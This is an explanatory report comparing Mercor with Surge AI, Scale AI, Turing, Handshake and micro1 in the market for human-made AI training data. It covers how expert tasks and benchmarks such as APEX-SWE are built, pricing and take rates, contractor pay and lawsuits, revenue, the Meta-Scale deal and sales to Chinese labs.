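# Mercor and its rivals in the market for AI training data: Surge AI, Scale AI, Turing, Handshake and micro1

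## What do Mercor and its rivals sell, and who does the work?

Mercor is a San Francisco company that recruits lawyers, doctors, bankers, software engineers and other professionals, and charges AI companies for their work in training and testing models. Its main rivals are Surge AI, Scale AI, Turing, Handshake and micro1. All six sell human data, meaning the examples, judgments, tests and scoring criteria that people make to train or evaluate AI models. Their most important customers are frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable general models. All six are private, so most of what outsiders know about them comes from press reports, leaked documents, investors and the companies' marketing.

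### Why labs pay for human data

A language model first learns from a very large body of text by predicting which words come next. That makes it fluent but not very helpful. Mercor's *When humans are needed*, a guide for prospective customers, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020. When a user asked for a French translation of "I want to go to the park", the model would often continue in English, adding that it was a nice day, because that text was more likely to come next.

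Labs fix this in post-training, which comes after the model's first pass over all that text and is meant to make it useful, accurate and able to do tasks. People contribute in two basic ways. They rank several answers to the same prompt, and the lab uses the rankings to teach the model which kinds of answer people prefer. They also write ideal answers for the model to imitate. Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm, lists two newer products in its profile of Mercor. One is the rubric, a list of criteria written by an expert that software can use to score a model's answer. The other is the reinforcement learning environment, a simulated workplace or piece of software where a model practises tasks and is scored automatically.

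Mercor argues against using AI models to produce this data because a model trained on another model's output picks up its errors, and models tend to favour their own style when they evaluate work. Mercor has an obvious interest in making this argument, though it concedes that synthetic data works well for a developer who only wants to catch up with the leaders. The argument is also weaker where a computer can check the result, as in mathematics and much of programming, because a lab can then train a model using automatic checks without human reviewers.

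The people doing the work have changed along with the products. Early on, AI companies such as OpenAI used contractors in Kenya, the Philippines and similar places through firms like Scale, at about a dollar an hour, according to Asplund's *LinkedIn for data labelers*. Mercor was one of the first data companies to recruit highly skilled professionals in the United States, according to TechCrunch's *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share*. Simple labelling is still a big part of the market but has diminishing returns, according to Quinn's *Organizing human intelligence to power the AI economy*, a profile for Mercor's investor Felicis.

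By mid-2025, Brendan Foody, Mercor's co-founder and chief executive, saw demand moving from academics to working consultants, doctors, lawyers and bankers, according to the interview summary in TBPN Digest's *Mercor CEO Brendan Foody working with 6 of the Mag 7* (2025). He reasoned that reinforcement learning had become good enough for models to master almost any task once somebody had built a test for it, so tests had become the scarce item. Programmers had been writing such tests for their own purposes for decades and had left them in public. Foody (2026) points out in *Organizing human intelligence to power the AI economy* that law, medicine and finance have no equivalent, so someone who does the job has to write the test.

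### One task, from request to delivery

According to its customer handbook, Mercor usually starts a project by proposing a scope and a method. It then searches its pool and shows the customer the profile of every person it has picked. Next it sets up the workflow, on its own software or the customer's, measures each contributor's quality and speed, and replaces those who fall short. Mercor calls this an "Open Box". Its model is the expert marketplace, in which a company finds and vets skilled contractors and supplies them for a share of what the customer pays. A managed data vendor instead runs the whole project itself and delivers finished data, often without showing who made it. In practice the two models overlap, since Mercor also licenses ready-made tasks, advertising more than 50,000 of them in *The AI Productivity Index for SWEs*.

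Labs rarely publish the tasks they commission. The closest public equivalent is APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark that Mercor released in March 2026 with Cognition, a developer of AI coding agents. Mercor was in effect its own customer, so the example shows how people make a task but not how a lab negotiates over one. Half of the benchmark's 200 tasks require a model to build something across several connected services. In the other half, called Observability, the model must find and repair a fault in a running system. *APEX-SWE* (Kottamasu, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers make one of these tasks.

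An engineer with at least three years' experience starts with a real bug reported on GitHub, the site where programmers share code, and the fix for it. The fix must run to at least 100 lines and touch at least three files. The engineer then builds a simulated workplace around the bug, with a copy of the code, a searchable store of logs, a ticket system and a team chat. Engineers write synthetic logs, mixing 10 to 20 lines that show symptoms of the fault into 500 to 1,000 lines of normal operation, so only about 1 to 4 per cent of the log is useful. The chat comes from the project's public discussions.

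The model has an hour to fix a bug, using a summary of the user's complaint and a description of the relevant functions. Unlike most bug-fixing benchmarks, this one doesn't supply a failing test that points towards the fault. Two other files are only for the grader. One contains the tests, and the other contains a reference fix, which proves that a solution exists and passes them. The model gets full credit if the tests that failed because of the bug now pass and those that passed before still pass, and no credit otherwise.

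Models most often fail because they search badly. On one task, DeepSeek V3.2 pulled up 16,515 characters of unfiltered log and changed the code despite a warning that the output was incomplete. Claude Opus 4.5, on the same task, narrowed its search from 15,729 characters to 264 and found the error. The best model in the paper, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 31.7% of the fault-finding tasks on a single try. Claude Opus 5 has since scored 63.5% on Mercor's leaderboard, so tasks that were hard in the spring may be of little use for training by the winter.

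The bug and the fix were already public, so the engineer mostly added judgment about what a believable failure looks like in a log, how much of a clue to leave in it, and which tests would accept any correct repair, not just the one the original developers chose. A second reviewer is especially useful for checking those tests. Hiremath, Kottamasu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Introducing the AI Productivity Index for Software Engineering* that engineers recruited by Mercor wrote the tasks, and that Cognition reviewed a subset of the tasks against its own experience of how production systems break.

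Unreviewed tasks are often flawed. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, an audit of another coding benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, human reviewers identified 249 broken tasks, or 34.1% of the set. Some had tests that required details missing from the instructions, so a model could do the job properly and still fail. An automated pipeline flagged 200 tasks, close enough to the human count that companies selling human review should be concerned.

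Tests also miss some problems, and rubrics are meant to catch some of them. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written code changes and rejected many that had passed the automated tests, for reasons that included poor code quality. Expert judgment is noisy too, since the same maintainers approved only 68% of a set of human-written changes that their projects had already accepted. A rubric turns that judgment into explicit criteria. In APEX-SWE, the engineer who worked on a task writes criteria for function, robustness and style (one reads "Mutex must be locked before reading current values"), and a language model checks the finished work against each. Once the criteria are written, software can apply them any number of times.

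Kottamasu and colleagues rank the models by the tests alone, although Mercor's product page gives the impression that rubrics decide the ranking. The tests and rubrics can give different results. On the system-building tasks, Grok 4 passed the tests 36.3% of the time but met only 46.4% of the robustness criteria, while Kimi K2 Instruct scored 75.0% on the rubrics but passed the tests 18.3% of the time.

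Mercor delivered APEX-SWE by publishing 50 sample tasks and keeping the 200 that count towards the score hidden. Secrecy has commercial value because models may have already seen public tasks. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every frontier model the company tested could reproduce the original fix, or specifics of the problem's wording, for some tasks in that older public benchmark. When Mercor extended a public coding test with its own hidden tasks, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 93.5% to 82.0%. Memorisation would explain the drop, but so would harder tasks, and Mercor has an interest in the first explanation because it sells hidden tasks. Models may also have seen some of the material behind APEX-SWE, because its fault-finding problems are based on public fixes, but they cannot have seen the scripted log beforehand.

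### Where the six companies came from

Mercor began as a recruiting business, and none of its founders set out to make training data. Roytburg (2025) recounts in Fortune that Foody, Adarsh Hiremath and Surya Midha, who had been on the same school debating team, started the company in 2023 after a hackathon in São Paulo, where they came up with the idea of matching companies with skilled engineers abroad for a cut of each deal. At first they paired Indian developers with American start-ups by hand, using WhatsApp and Google Sheets. By mid-2023 they had built software to conduct the interviews.

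Mercor entered the data trade through Scale, which later became a rival. In early 2024 Scale asked Mercor for 1,200 software engineers, according to *Feeding the machine*, an article in The Verge. Quinn puts the number at more than 1,000 and says that the engineers complained of missed pay and a badly run platform, and that Foody and Hiremath then decided to bypass Scale. Within a couple of months they were working directly with Cognition and a leading frontier lab. Quinn was telling Mercor's side of the story for one of its investors. Still, the size of the request suggests that Scale could not find enough good programmers among the hundreds of thousands of workers it already had.

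Mercor still finds people much like a hiring service. Applicants come through job listings and referrals, of which Foody counted 1.9 million by March 2026. An AI voice agent reads each applicant's résumé and conducts a 20-minute video interview with follow-up questions, which applicants may retake up to three times. Some roles add a written exercise, and Mercor also looks at GitHub profiles and academic citations. Applicants who pass don't have to qualify again for similar projects, but they must clear identity and background checks before any paid work. Cheating is a risk because no human conducts the interview, and Foody says the company's fraud team is training an AI agent to detect it. The method suits fields with recognisable careers, and Mercor's public benchmarks mostly cover such fields: banking, consulting, law, medicine and software.

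micro1 is the closest copy. It opened in 2022 as an AI recruiter with an automated interviewer named Zara, then moved into training data, and its supply works like Mercor's: conversational interviews, automated matching, and experts in both technical and professional fields.

Turing started more narrowly in 2018, supplying companies with remote software developers it had already tested. It entered the data business when OpenAI hired it to help train models to write code. Programming is still its strength, though it has since expanded into other kinds of economically valuable work.

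Handshake, by contrast, already had a network of potential workers when it added AI training in 2025. It has run a job site for students and recent graduates since 2014, and more than 1,500 educational institutions take part. The site is a good place to find graduate students and subject specialists, but a less obvious place to find a surgeon with twenty years' practice. Even so, Hornstein and Weinberg list Handshake in The Information among the firms that contract with lawyers, doctors and PhD holders to grade models' answers. Handshake checks the quality of the work on its own annotation platform, which makes it more like a managed vendor than a staffing agency.

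Scale and Surge began as data companies. Scale started in 2016 by organising very large numbers of people to do fairly simple labelling. It now offers model evaluation and training data that mixes text with images and other media. Meta has owned almost half of the company since 2025. Surge was founded in 2020 by Edwin Chen. According to Contrary Research's *Surge AI*, Chen and an early engineer, Andrew Mauboussin, had both worked on content moderation and data quality at Twitter, where they saw how hard it is to label large amounts of data accurately. Surge has no equivalent of Mercor's AI recruiting system and competes on the quality of the finished data. The experts it advertises include Supreme Court litigators, McKinsey principals and recording artists with platinum records.

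All but one of the companies have a large reported headcount. Scale's figure is its own claim, and the other rivals' figures are second-hand, from Contrary Research in early 2026.

| Company | Original business | Size of pool | Whom the number counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | Hiring engineers abroad | More than 5 million (November 2026) | Experts in its network |
| Surge AI | Quality-controlled annotation | About 1 million | Annotators |
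| Scale AI | Mass labelling | More than 700,000 | People with college or higher degrees |
| Turing | Remote software developers | More than 3 million | Developers |
| Handshake | Student job site | 18 million | Students and alumni on the job site |
| micro1 | AI-run recruiting | No figure from Contrary Research | |

These numbers mostly measure who has signed up. Only Mercor's can be compared with a count of people at work. *When you go from $2 million a month* (Brazeal and Shimozawa, 2026), a post on the company's engineering blog from 8 May, gives more than 30,000 contractors active each week. Two months earlier, Foody had put the network at over four million. On those figures, fewer than one registered expert in a hundred was working in a given week. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, says Mercor has hired more than 100,000 people in total, still a small fraction of the network.

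That makes one of Mercor's recent claims hard to believe. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026) describes the five million as "getting paid" to train AI models, but most of them can only be people Mercor could call on for work. Contrary Research had already reported more than 30,000 active contractors in October 2025, so there is no sign that the number of people working grew in step with the number registered over the following months.

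A large pool of contributors helps when a lab wants forty radiologists within days. But Foody also told Quinn that the top 10 to 20% of contributors account for most of the improvement in models. If he is right, the size of the pool matters less than how well a company can pick from it. Handshake would easily lead the industry by headcount alone, because millions of people joined it to look for a job.

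## How do their prices, pay and revenue compare?

Mercor and its rivals make money from the difference between what customers pay and what contractors receive, which they set in two main ways.

### Open Box and Black Box

Under its "Open Box" model, Mercor bills by the hour and charges a flat percentage on top of the expert's pay, and the customer keeps control of the data. In its handbook, Mercor contrasts this with the "Black Box" of managed data vendors, which negotiate a price per task. Mercor argues that negotiating slows down research, and that such a vendor can raise its profit by using cheaper people and hiding who did the work and how long it took.

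This is a seller's description, and it is old, since the handbook mentions 300,000 experts and Mercor now advertises more than five million. It also leaves out the drawback of hourly billing. If an expert spends three hours on a task that should take two, the customer pays for the extra hour and Mercor takes its percentage of that payment. Under a fixed price, the vendor bears that cost. Hourly billing probably suits a lab that is still working out what it wants and changes its instructions every few days, but a lab that wants 10,000 tasks of a familiar kind has good reason to prefer a fixed price.

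Surge and Scale are closest to the Black Box. According to Sacra's *Mercor versus Scale and Surge*, both recruit the workers, send them tasks through their own software, measure the quality of the results and take on large managed projects. Scale also sells labelling and evaluation software as well as labour, so it is hard to say what an hour of work costs. Surge is not a complete black box, because its customers can specify a narrow profile for the workers, and it tracks accuracy on questions with known answers, agreement between annotators and a trust score for each worker.

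Handshake also does much more than supply people. According to *一家校园招聘平台，一年多出10亿美元的AI训练生意* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, when a lab finds that its agent cannot handle an oil and gas task, Handshake finds people who have done that job, recreates the files and software they use, and designs tasks with scoring criteria. Turing began by supplying developers, which is usually hourly work, but what it sells to labs has no public price.

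micro1 has started paying for raw material as well as labour. Constantin (2026), in *micro1 commits $1bn to company data for AI agents, financed by Citi*, reports that it will spend $1 billion over twelve months on buying and licensing companies' operational data, from which it builds reinforcement learning environments. It offers more than $100,000 for a basic partnership, more than $500,000 for large datasets or continuing work across several teams, and more than $1 million for highly unusual data. Those are micro1's costs, and its prices to labs could be much higher or lower. The plan carries a risk that a pure marketplace avoids, because micro1 may pay for data that no lab then wants.

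Mercor is also adding to the ready-made products it sells. In July 2026 it bought Deeptune, a start-up whose team had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for agents to practise on. Mercor can sell such a product to several customers after paying for the work once, so pricing it as a percentage of an expert's hourly pay would make little sense. Sacra expects the two business models to keep converging, with Mercor moving towards managed work while Scale and Surge recruit more specialists.

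### Markup and take rate

People in this market quote Mercor's fee in two ways that are easy to confuse. The markup, m, is the fee as a percentage of the contractor's pay. The take rate, t, is the same fee as a percentage of the customer's whole payment. If the contractor earns P, the fee is mP and the customer pays P + mP, so:

t = mP / (P + mP) = m / (1 + m)

The take rate is always lower than the markup on the same work. With a 35% markup, the customer pays $135 for work that earns the contractor $100. The company keeps $35 of that $135, a take rate of about 26%.

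Leaked financial documents reportedly put Mercor's gross margin at about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026. These figures come from 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese summary of The Information's report on the documents. The summary contains at least one error elsewhere, describing growth over the whole of 2025 as growth over the same half-year.

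The table applies these percentages to an hour of work paid at $95, Mercor's reported average in 2025. Contractor pay is assumed to be the only direct cost, so gross margin and take rate are the same.

| Case | Markup | Take rate | Customer pays | Mercor keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% markup | 35% | 26% | $128 | $33 |
| 2025 margin | 37% | 27% | $130 | $35 |
| Second-quarter 2026 margin | 49% | 33% | $142 | $47 |
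| 35% take rate | 54% | 35% | $146 | $51 |

The often-quoted "35% take rate" does not fit Mercor's 2025 margin, but a 35% markup comes very close. Somebody probably mistook the markup for the take rate and others repeated it, though this is only an inference.

The mistake would also affect estimates of Mercor's size. In *Mercor*, the investment newsletter selinasstack starts from the company's statement in October 2025 that it was paying out more than $1.5 million a day, or about $548 million a year. If that is 65% of what customers pay, gross revenue was about $840 million a year, which is the newsletter's figure. If Mercor was instead adding 35% to contractors' pay, gross revenue was about $740 million a year.

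Another possible explanation is that Mercor had a true take rate of 35% but spent another 8% of revenue on other direct costs, such as computing, which can also reduce gross margin. Foody says that Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on employees' salaries, though he doesn't say how much of this counts as a direct cost. But 茄子 also reports that about two-thirds of revenue goes to contractors. With a 33% margin, that leaves almost nothing for other direct costs, at least in 2026, so the confusion between markup and take rate is the better explanation.

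Mercor's margin rose from 27% to 33%, possibly because it charged customers more for the same work, paid contractors less, or sold more finished data. If the customer's price had stayed at $130 an hour, the higher margin would have reduced the contractor's pay from $95 to $87.

虎嗅网 reports that Handshake pays experts 60 to 70% of its AI revenue, which leaves a take rate of 30 to 40% and implies a markup of 43 to 67%. Mercor's second-quarter margin falls within the same take-rate range, so there is no sign that either company can charge a much higher fee than the other.

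### What the contractors earn

An average of $95 an hour covers a very wide range of pay. selinasstack puts Scale's pay at about $20 an hour for generalists in the United States and up to $150 for some specialists. DataAnnotation, the site through which Surge recruits many of its workers, has advertised rates starting at about $20 for general tasks and $40 for programming. Pay differs much more between generalists and specialists than it appears to between companies hiring for the same kind of work.

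Mercor also hires at the bottom of this range. In late 2025 the press reported that it had moved contractors from a project paying $21 an hour to another paying $16, a drop of 24%. The lower rate could partly reflect different work, but it was below California's minimum wage for employees at the time, $16.50, and far below the pay of the lawyers and doctors in Mercor's marketing.

Who gained from the lower rate depends on how Mercor charged the customer. With a flat 35% markup, the customer's price would have fallen from $28.35 to $21.60 an hour and Mercor's fee from $7.35 to $5.60, so the customer would have received the whole saving. With a fixed price of $28.35, Mercor would have kept the extra $5 and raised its take rate from 26% to 44%. The Open Box therefore removes one incentive to cut workers' pay, provided that Mercor uses it for large generalist projects, but customers can still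 ask for cheaper workers.

It is also hard to infer income from hourly rates, because most contractors seem to work part-time. In October 2025, Mercor paid its 30,000 active contractors $1.5 million a day, or about $350 a week each. By June 2026 its annualized revenue was $2 billion. If two-thirds of that went to contractors and about 30,000 were still active, they earned an average of roughly $860 a week. A contractor could earn that by working about nine hours at $95 an hour or full-time at about $21 an hour.

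These estimates are rough because Mercor gives only minimums for its daily payments and number of contractors. But if they are close, much of Mercor's growth came from more work or better pay for each active contractor, and less from having more active contractors.

### Why contractor status matters

All of these prices depend on treating the workers as independent contractors. Employers in the United States normally pay Social Security and Medicare taxes of 7.65% on top of wages. For a worker paid $95 an hour, that is about $7.27, or about a fifth of the $35 that Mercor kept in 2025. Employees can also be entitled to overtime, paid training time and other protections. The minimum wage also matters for a generalist paid $16 an hour.

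Workers have challenged this arrangement in court:

- **Scale:** In December 2024 a former contractor sued in San Francisco, alleging that the company had wrongly classified workers and underpaid them. Another contractor brought a similar case in January 2025.
- **Surge:** In May 2025 a DataAnnotation worker filed a proposed class action in the same city, with claims that included unpaid training.

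The US Department of Labor also investigated Scale's pay practices but dropped the matter in May 2025. That decision does not stop workers from suing under state law.

California sets a demanding test for classifying workers as independent contractors. A company must show that the worker is free from its control, does work outside its usual business and has an independent trade. The second condition is hard to meet for a company whose whole business is selling such work. The state exempts some licensed professionals, including doctors and lawyers, and applies an older, more flexible test to them, but a lawyer who writes rubrics may not count as practising law.

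Customers want Mercor to monitor contractors and replace the weaker ones, as it promises to do, but a worker's lawyer could cite that control as evidence that the contractors are really employees. A surgeon who works a few hours a week from home alongside a hospital job looks much more like an independent contractor than someone who depends on a full week's work at $16 an hour. The legal risk is probably greatest in the large, low-paid projects, which also have the least room to absorb extra costs.

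### Revenue and valuation

The Information reports that Mercor had $614 million in gross revenue in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. Its gross revenue for 2025 was therefore about $361 million. With a 27% margin, Mercor kept about $98 million of that 2025 revenue.

Foody has also said that annualized revenue passed $2 billion in June, according to *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026). This is consistent with a half-year total below $1 billion, because annualized revenue is one recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. A figure of $2 billion means about $167 million in June, which leaves $447 million for January to May, or an average of $89 million a month.

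中财网's *Mercor估值飙至200亿美元 AI收入四个月翻倍* (2026), a Chinese financial news item, reports that Foody said the run rate had doubled in four months, which implies revenue of about $83 million in February. At a constant monthly growth rate, the half-year total would have been about $680 million. The actual total was lower, so the growth must have come late. Either sales jumped in the last weeks of the period or Foody annualized an unusually good stretch. The run rate and the half-year total can both be true, but the run rate depends heavily on June being a normal month. Mercor told investors it expected to reach $2.8 billion by the end of the year. Foody's announcement of the November funding round gives no newer revenue figure.

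The Information reported that Handshake's gross annualized AI revenue was nearly $1 billion in spring 2026, up from $550 million in January. On 31 August its chief executive, Garrett Lord, still put the AI business at about $1 billion and said that $2 billion was in sight, according to 虎嗅网. Growth may have slowed over the summer, or Lord may have been using an older or rounder number. Handshake reportedly keeps about $300 million of that $1 billion, and the remaining 70% matches the upper end of what it says it pays experts.

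The other four companies are harder to compare, because the public figures are older and usually don't specify gross or net.

| Company | Gross revenue | Net revenue | Revenue, gross or net unclear | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $614 million (first half of 2026); $2 billion run rate (June 2026) | About $660 million run rate (June 2026, calculated from the 33% margin) | | $20 billion (November 2026) |
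| Handshake | Nearly $1 billion run rate, AI only (spring 2026) | About $300 million, AI only (August 2026) | Just over $200 million annualized, student recruiting (August 2026) | $3.5 billion (January 2022) |
| Surge AI | | | Estimated $1.2 billion (2024) | More than $15 billion sought (July 2025) |
| Scale AI | | | $1.5 billion annualized (end of 2024) | $29 billion (June 2025) |
| Turing | | | $300 million annualized (early 2025) | $2.2 billion (March 2025) |
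| micro1 | | | $100 million annualized (December 2025) | $500 million (September 2025) |

Mercor's valuation doubled from $10 billion in October 2025 to $20 billion, which is ten times its gross run rate but about thirty times the part it keeps. The November round raised $750 million, some of which bought shares from employees. Mercor has not said how much was new money for the business.

Scale's $29 billion valuation is larger but older. It comes from Meta's purchase of a 49% non-voting stake for $14.3 billion, and it was still the latest confirmed valuation in December 2026, according to 新浪财经's *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (2026), a Chinese news flash. Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI work as part of the deal, so the price may partly reflect what Meta would pay to hire him. selinasstack mentions a $2 billion revenue run rate by the end of 2025, but also says other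 labs had become hesitant to use Scale after the deal.

Scale's revenue is also becoming less comparable with Mercor's. Dina (2026) reports in *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO* that Scale's applications business is on course to overtake its data business within 18 months. Scale's total revenue could therefore grow even if its revenue from human data falls.

Surge's revenue figures conflict. Sacra estimates that the company earned $1.2 billion in 2024, but selinasstack reports that it crossed a $1 billion run rate in mid-2025. A difference in definitions or a late report of an earlier milestone is a more likely explanation than a fall in revenue. Surge had reached that size without outside investors, so no funding round had set its valuation. The $15 billion in the table is the valuation Reuters reported it was seeking.

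The figures for Turing and micro1 are too old to show how large either company is now. The $1 billion that micro1 plans to spend on company data over twelve months is ten times its annualized revenue in December 2025. Citi and Hercules Capital are lending the money, so micro1 will need either much higher sales or lenders willing to wait a long time for repayment.

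## Who buys from whom, and what changed in 2025?

Before June 2025, Scale was the best-known company in this market, but it was probably no longer the largest. *Feeding the machine* puts Scale's 2024 revenue at $870 million and Surge's at more than $1 billion. Surge attracted less attention, perhaps because it had no funding rounds to announce. It had been profitable from the start, and Chen still owned about 75% of it.

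Scale depended heavily on Google, which planned to spend about $200 million with it in 2025, according to Sacra's *Meta stake triggers Scale client exodus*. That was nearly a quarter of Scale's 2024 revenue. The labs' move from generalists to experts had also given Scale reason to worry, even before Meta's offer.

### Meta buys almost half of Scale

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang, to run Meta's AI work. Meta competes with most of the labs that were buying from Scale, and several of them soon stopped or cut back their orders.

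The evidence is best for OpenAI, because a spokesperson confirmed the decision within days. According to Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025), the spokesperson said that Scale met only a small fraction of OpenAI's data needs, and that OpenAI had begun to wind down the work before the deal because it wanted more specialized data. Sacra says the wind-down began shortly after the deal. OpenAI's account is first-hand and fits the wider move towards experts, so Meta's investment probably sped up a departure already under way.

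The evidence that Google left Scale is weaker. Buteau's *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI* cites a June 2025 Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that Google planned to leave, but this doesn't show that it did. TechCrunch says many labs stopped working with Scale but doesn't list them.

Scale's layoffs and messages to staff leave little doubt that it lost a lot of work. In July it laid off about 200 employees, 14% of its staff, and dropped 500 contractors, according to Government Technology's *Bay Area AI Company Cuts Staffing Following $14.3B Meta Investment*. Jason Droege, then the interim chief executive, told staff that Scale had expanded its generative AI capacity "too quickly". In a memo quoted by The American Bazaar, he also said he hoped to "win back customers that have slowed down work with us".

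At least two big customers, OpenAI and Google, apparently still buy from Scale AI, though either may have stopped for a time. *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026) names both among the labs that Scale's frontier data team works for. The article summarizes a Business Insider story and may be repeating an old customer list. It gives no amounts, so it doesn't show that Google is spending anything like $200 million.

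### Why a supplier's owner matters

A lab mostly buys training data for things its models do badly. Suppose it orders 5,000 tasks in which an agent must find a fault in a server log. A rival who saw that order would learn that the lab's current model is poor at this, that the lab thinks training can fix it, and roughly when to expect an improvement. The rubrics would reveal even more, since they define what the lab counts as a good answer. According to Sacra, customers also hand over unreleased model outputs, safety data and product roadmaps.

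Meta's shares in Scale carry no votes, so the purchase gave Meta no formal power to demand any of this. But Wang had spent years running the company that handled it, and he now worked for a competitor of Scale's customers. A customer had no good way to check what Wang remembered or what Scale's remaining staff might pass on, and it could avoid the risk by buying elsewhere.

Sacra's *Meta's Scale stake triggers customer exodus* argues that looking independent became the fastest way to win orders because suppliers did similar work. The claim that their work was similar is doubtful. OpenAI said it left Scale because it needed more specialized data, which would make no sense if every supplier offered much the same thing.

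An independent supplier has less reason to leak one customer's plans to another, but it still works for several competitors at once and learns from all of them. Foody presents this as an advantage when describing Mercor's work for labs and for ordinary companies: "What we learn on one side makes us better on the other." He presumably means general methods, not customers' confidential tasks, but the two are hard to separate when the method is a clever way of testing a model.

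### Where the work went

Growth at Mercor, Surge and micro1 sped up after OpenAI and Google DeepMind reportedly left Scale, according to TechCrunch's *Micro1, a Scale AI competitor, touts crossing $100M ARR*. The figures show this most clearly for micro1, whose annualized revenue more than doubled between September and December 2025. But micro1 started from a small base, so a few new contracts would have been enough to produce that increase.

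Even part of Google's $200 million budget would have been a large sum for Mercor in 2025. But winning the whole budget could not account for Mercor's growth in the first half of 2026, so most of that growth must have come from other orders, including labs spending more than before.

Reuters reported in July 2025 that Surge was considering raising $1 billion, its first outside investment, at a valuation of $15 billion. Meta had just valued Scale at almost twice as much, even though Surge had higher revenue in 2024. This is another sign that Meta was paying partly for Wang.

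Handshake entered the business in 2025, just as labs were looking for alternatives to Scale. Some of its new work would probably have gone to Scale otherwise, but Handshake already had a network of graduates and could have grown quickly anyway. Turing's last public revenue figure dates from before the Meta deal, so it's unclear whether Turing gained much.

In September 2025, Scale sued Mercor and a former Scale employee who had moved there, alleging that the employee took more than 100 confidential documents and pitched Mercor to one of Scale's largest customers. Mercor said it had no interest in Scale's trade secrets and had offered to have the files destroyed. Neither account settles what happened. The documents were largely about customers and how to serve them, which is valuable information because a single lab can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to a supplier.

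### The customers

Suppliers rarely publish full customer lists, and labs rarely confirm them. The table lists customers named in the press, in fundraising documents or by the suppliers themselves. It leaves out Chinese customers, for whom the evidence is different.

| Supplier | AI developers | Other customers |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Reflection AI, Thinking Machines Lab, Cognition; Meta until spring 2026 | Ramp, Blue Owl, Citi |
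| Surge AI | OpenAI | |
| Scale AI | OpenAI, Google | Mayo Clinic, Simpson Thacher, government agencies |
| Turing | OpenAI | |
| Handshake | Labs, not named | Employers that use its job site |
| micro1 | Microsoft | Fortune 100 companies, not named |

The table lists OpenAI beside four of the six companies, and even this understates the overlap. *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI* (King, 2026) describes Surge, Mercor, Turing and a smaller firm, AfterQuery, as suppliers to Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and the Pentagon, but doesn't match each supplier to its customers.

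Meta is one of the labs that use several suppliers. It owned almost half of Scale but was still buying from Mercor in early 2026, so ownership was not enough to win Scale all of Meta's work.

Labs probably spread their orders among suppliers for several reasons. A supplier with good programmers may have few radiologists. A lab that uses four suppliers can compare their work, and each supplier sees only part of the lab's plans. The lab can also drop a supplier quickly, as OpenAI did when it started to leave one that met only a small part of its needs.

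The suppliers don't have the same freedom. About 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from makers of foundation models, the large general models that other AI products run on, according to documents seen by The Information. That is about $559 million of its $614 million in gross revenue. These customers include newer labs such as Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab as well as the largest ones, and the 91% figure doesn't show how much came from the largest single customer. Mercor would be in a much weaker position if two labs accounted for most of that revenue than if ten shared it evenly.

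None of the rivals has a directly comparable public figure, but rough limits can be set for two of them. Handshake's student recruiting business brings in just over $200 million a year, compared with about $1 billion from AI work, so labs can account for at most about five-sixths of its total revenue. Scale's data business was still larger than its applications business in July 2026. Both companies therefore seem less dependent on labs than Mercor, though Handshake's other business is small and Scale's became a priority partly because labs had left.

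Mercor is trying to widen its customer base. According to 茄子, its fundraising material lists the financial companies Ramp, Blue Owl and Citi as customers. Citi is also one of the lenders behind micro1's plan to buy company data. Foody says that large technology companies, developers of open models, makers of AI applications and Fortune 500 companies are now adopting the services that Mercor built for frontier labs. These customers made up only 9% of revenue in the first half of the year, and some of the open-model developers would count as model makers anyway.

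### Sales to Chinese labs

Forbes estimates that six large Chinese labs together spend about $500 million a year with American data companies. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) attributes the figure to two entrepreneurs, who told Forbes they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. This third-hand estimate covers all kinds of data labelling and does not give a separate amount for reinforcement learning environments.

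In November 2026, the newsletter ChinaTalk named nine companies in connection with this work: Mercor, Surge, Turing, AfterQuery, Abundant, Pareto, DeccanAI, Eaglepoint and Invisible. It did not name Scale, Handshake or micro1. The evidence varies by company. ChinaTalk reviewed data indicating that Mercor had sold software engineering environments to Alibaba, and Forbes had already described messages between Mercor and an Alibaba employee about purchases. The research firm SemiAnalysis said it believed that Surge had sold environments to two Chinese labs, Moonshot and Z.ai, and that these environments did much to improve the models Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. SemiAnalysis did not present this as a documented sale.

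Mercor has published a test that gives some idea of what such data can do. It used 1,928 tasks written by specialists to post-train Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, one of Alibaba's models. With one attempt at each task, the model's score on 480 separate tasks rose from 16.11% to 27.29%. Mercor sells this kind of data and published the test as a demonstration, but an improvement of 11 percentage points from fewer than 2,000 tasks would interest any lab trying to catch up. The test is not evidence that Alibaba bought data from Mercor.

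Kulikova (2026), in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*, a Russian summary of a Forbes article from early December, reports that the founders of micro1 and Scale criticized Mercor for selling training data to Chinese customers. Foody confirmed that Mercor has such customers but said they bring in less than 1% of its revenue, and denied that Mercor was helping them copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The critics have a commercial interest, since a lab worried about Mercor might move its orders to micro1 or Scale.

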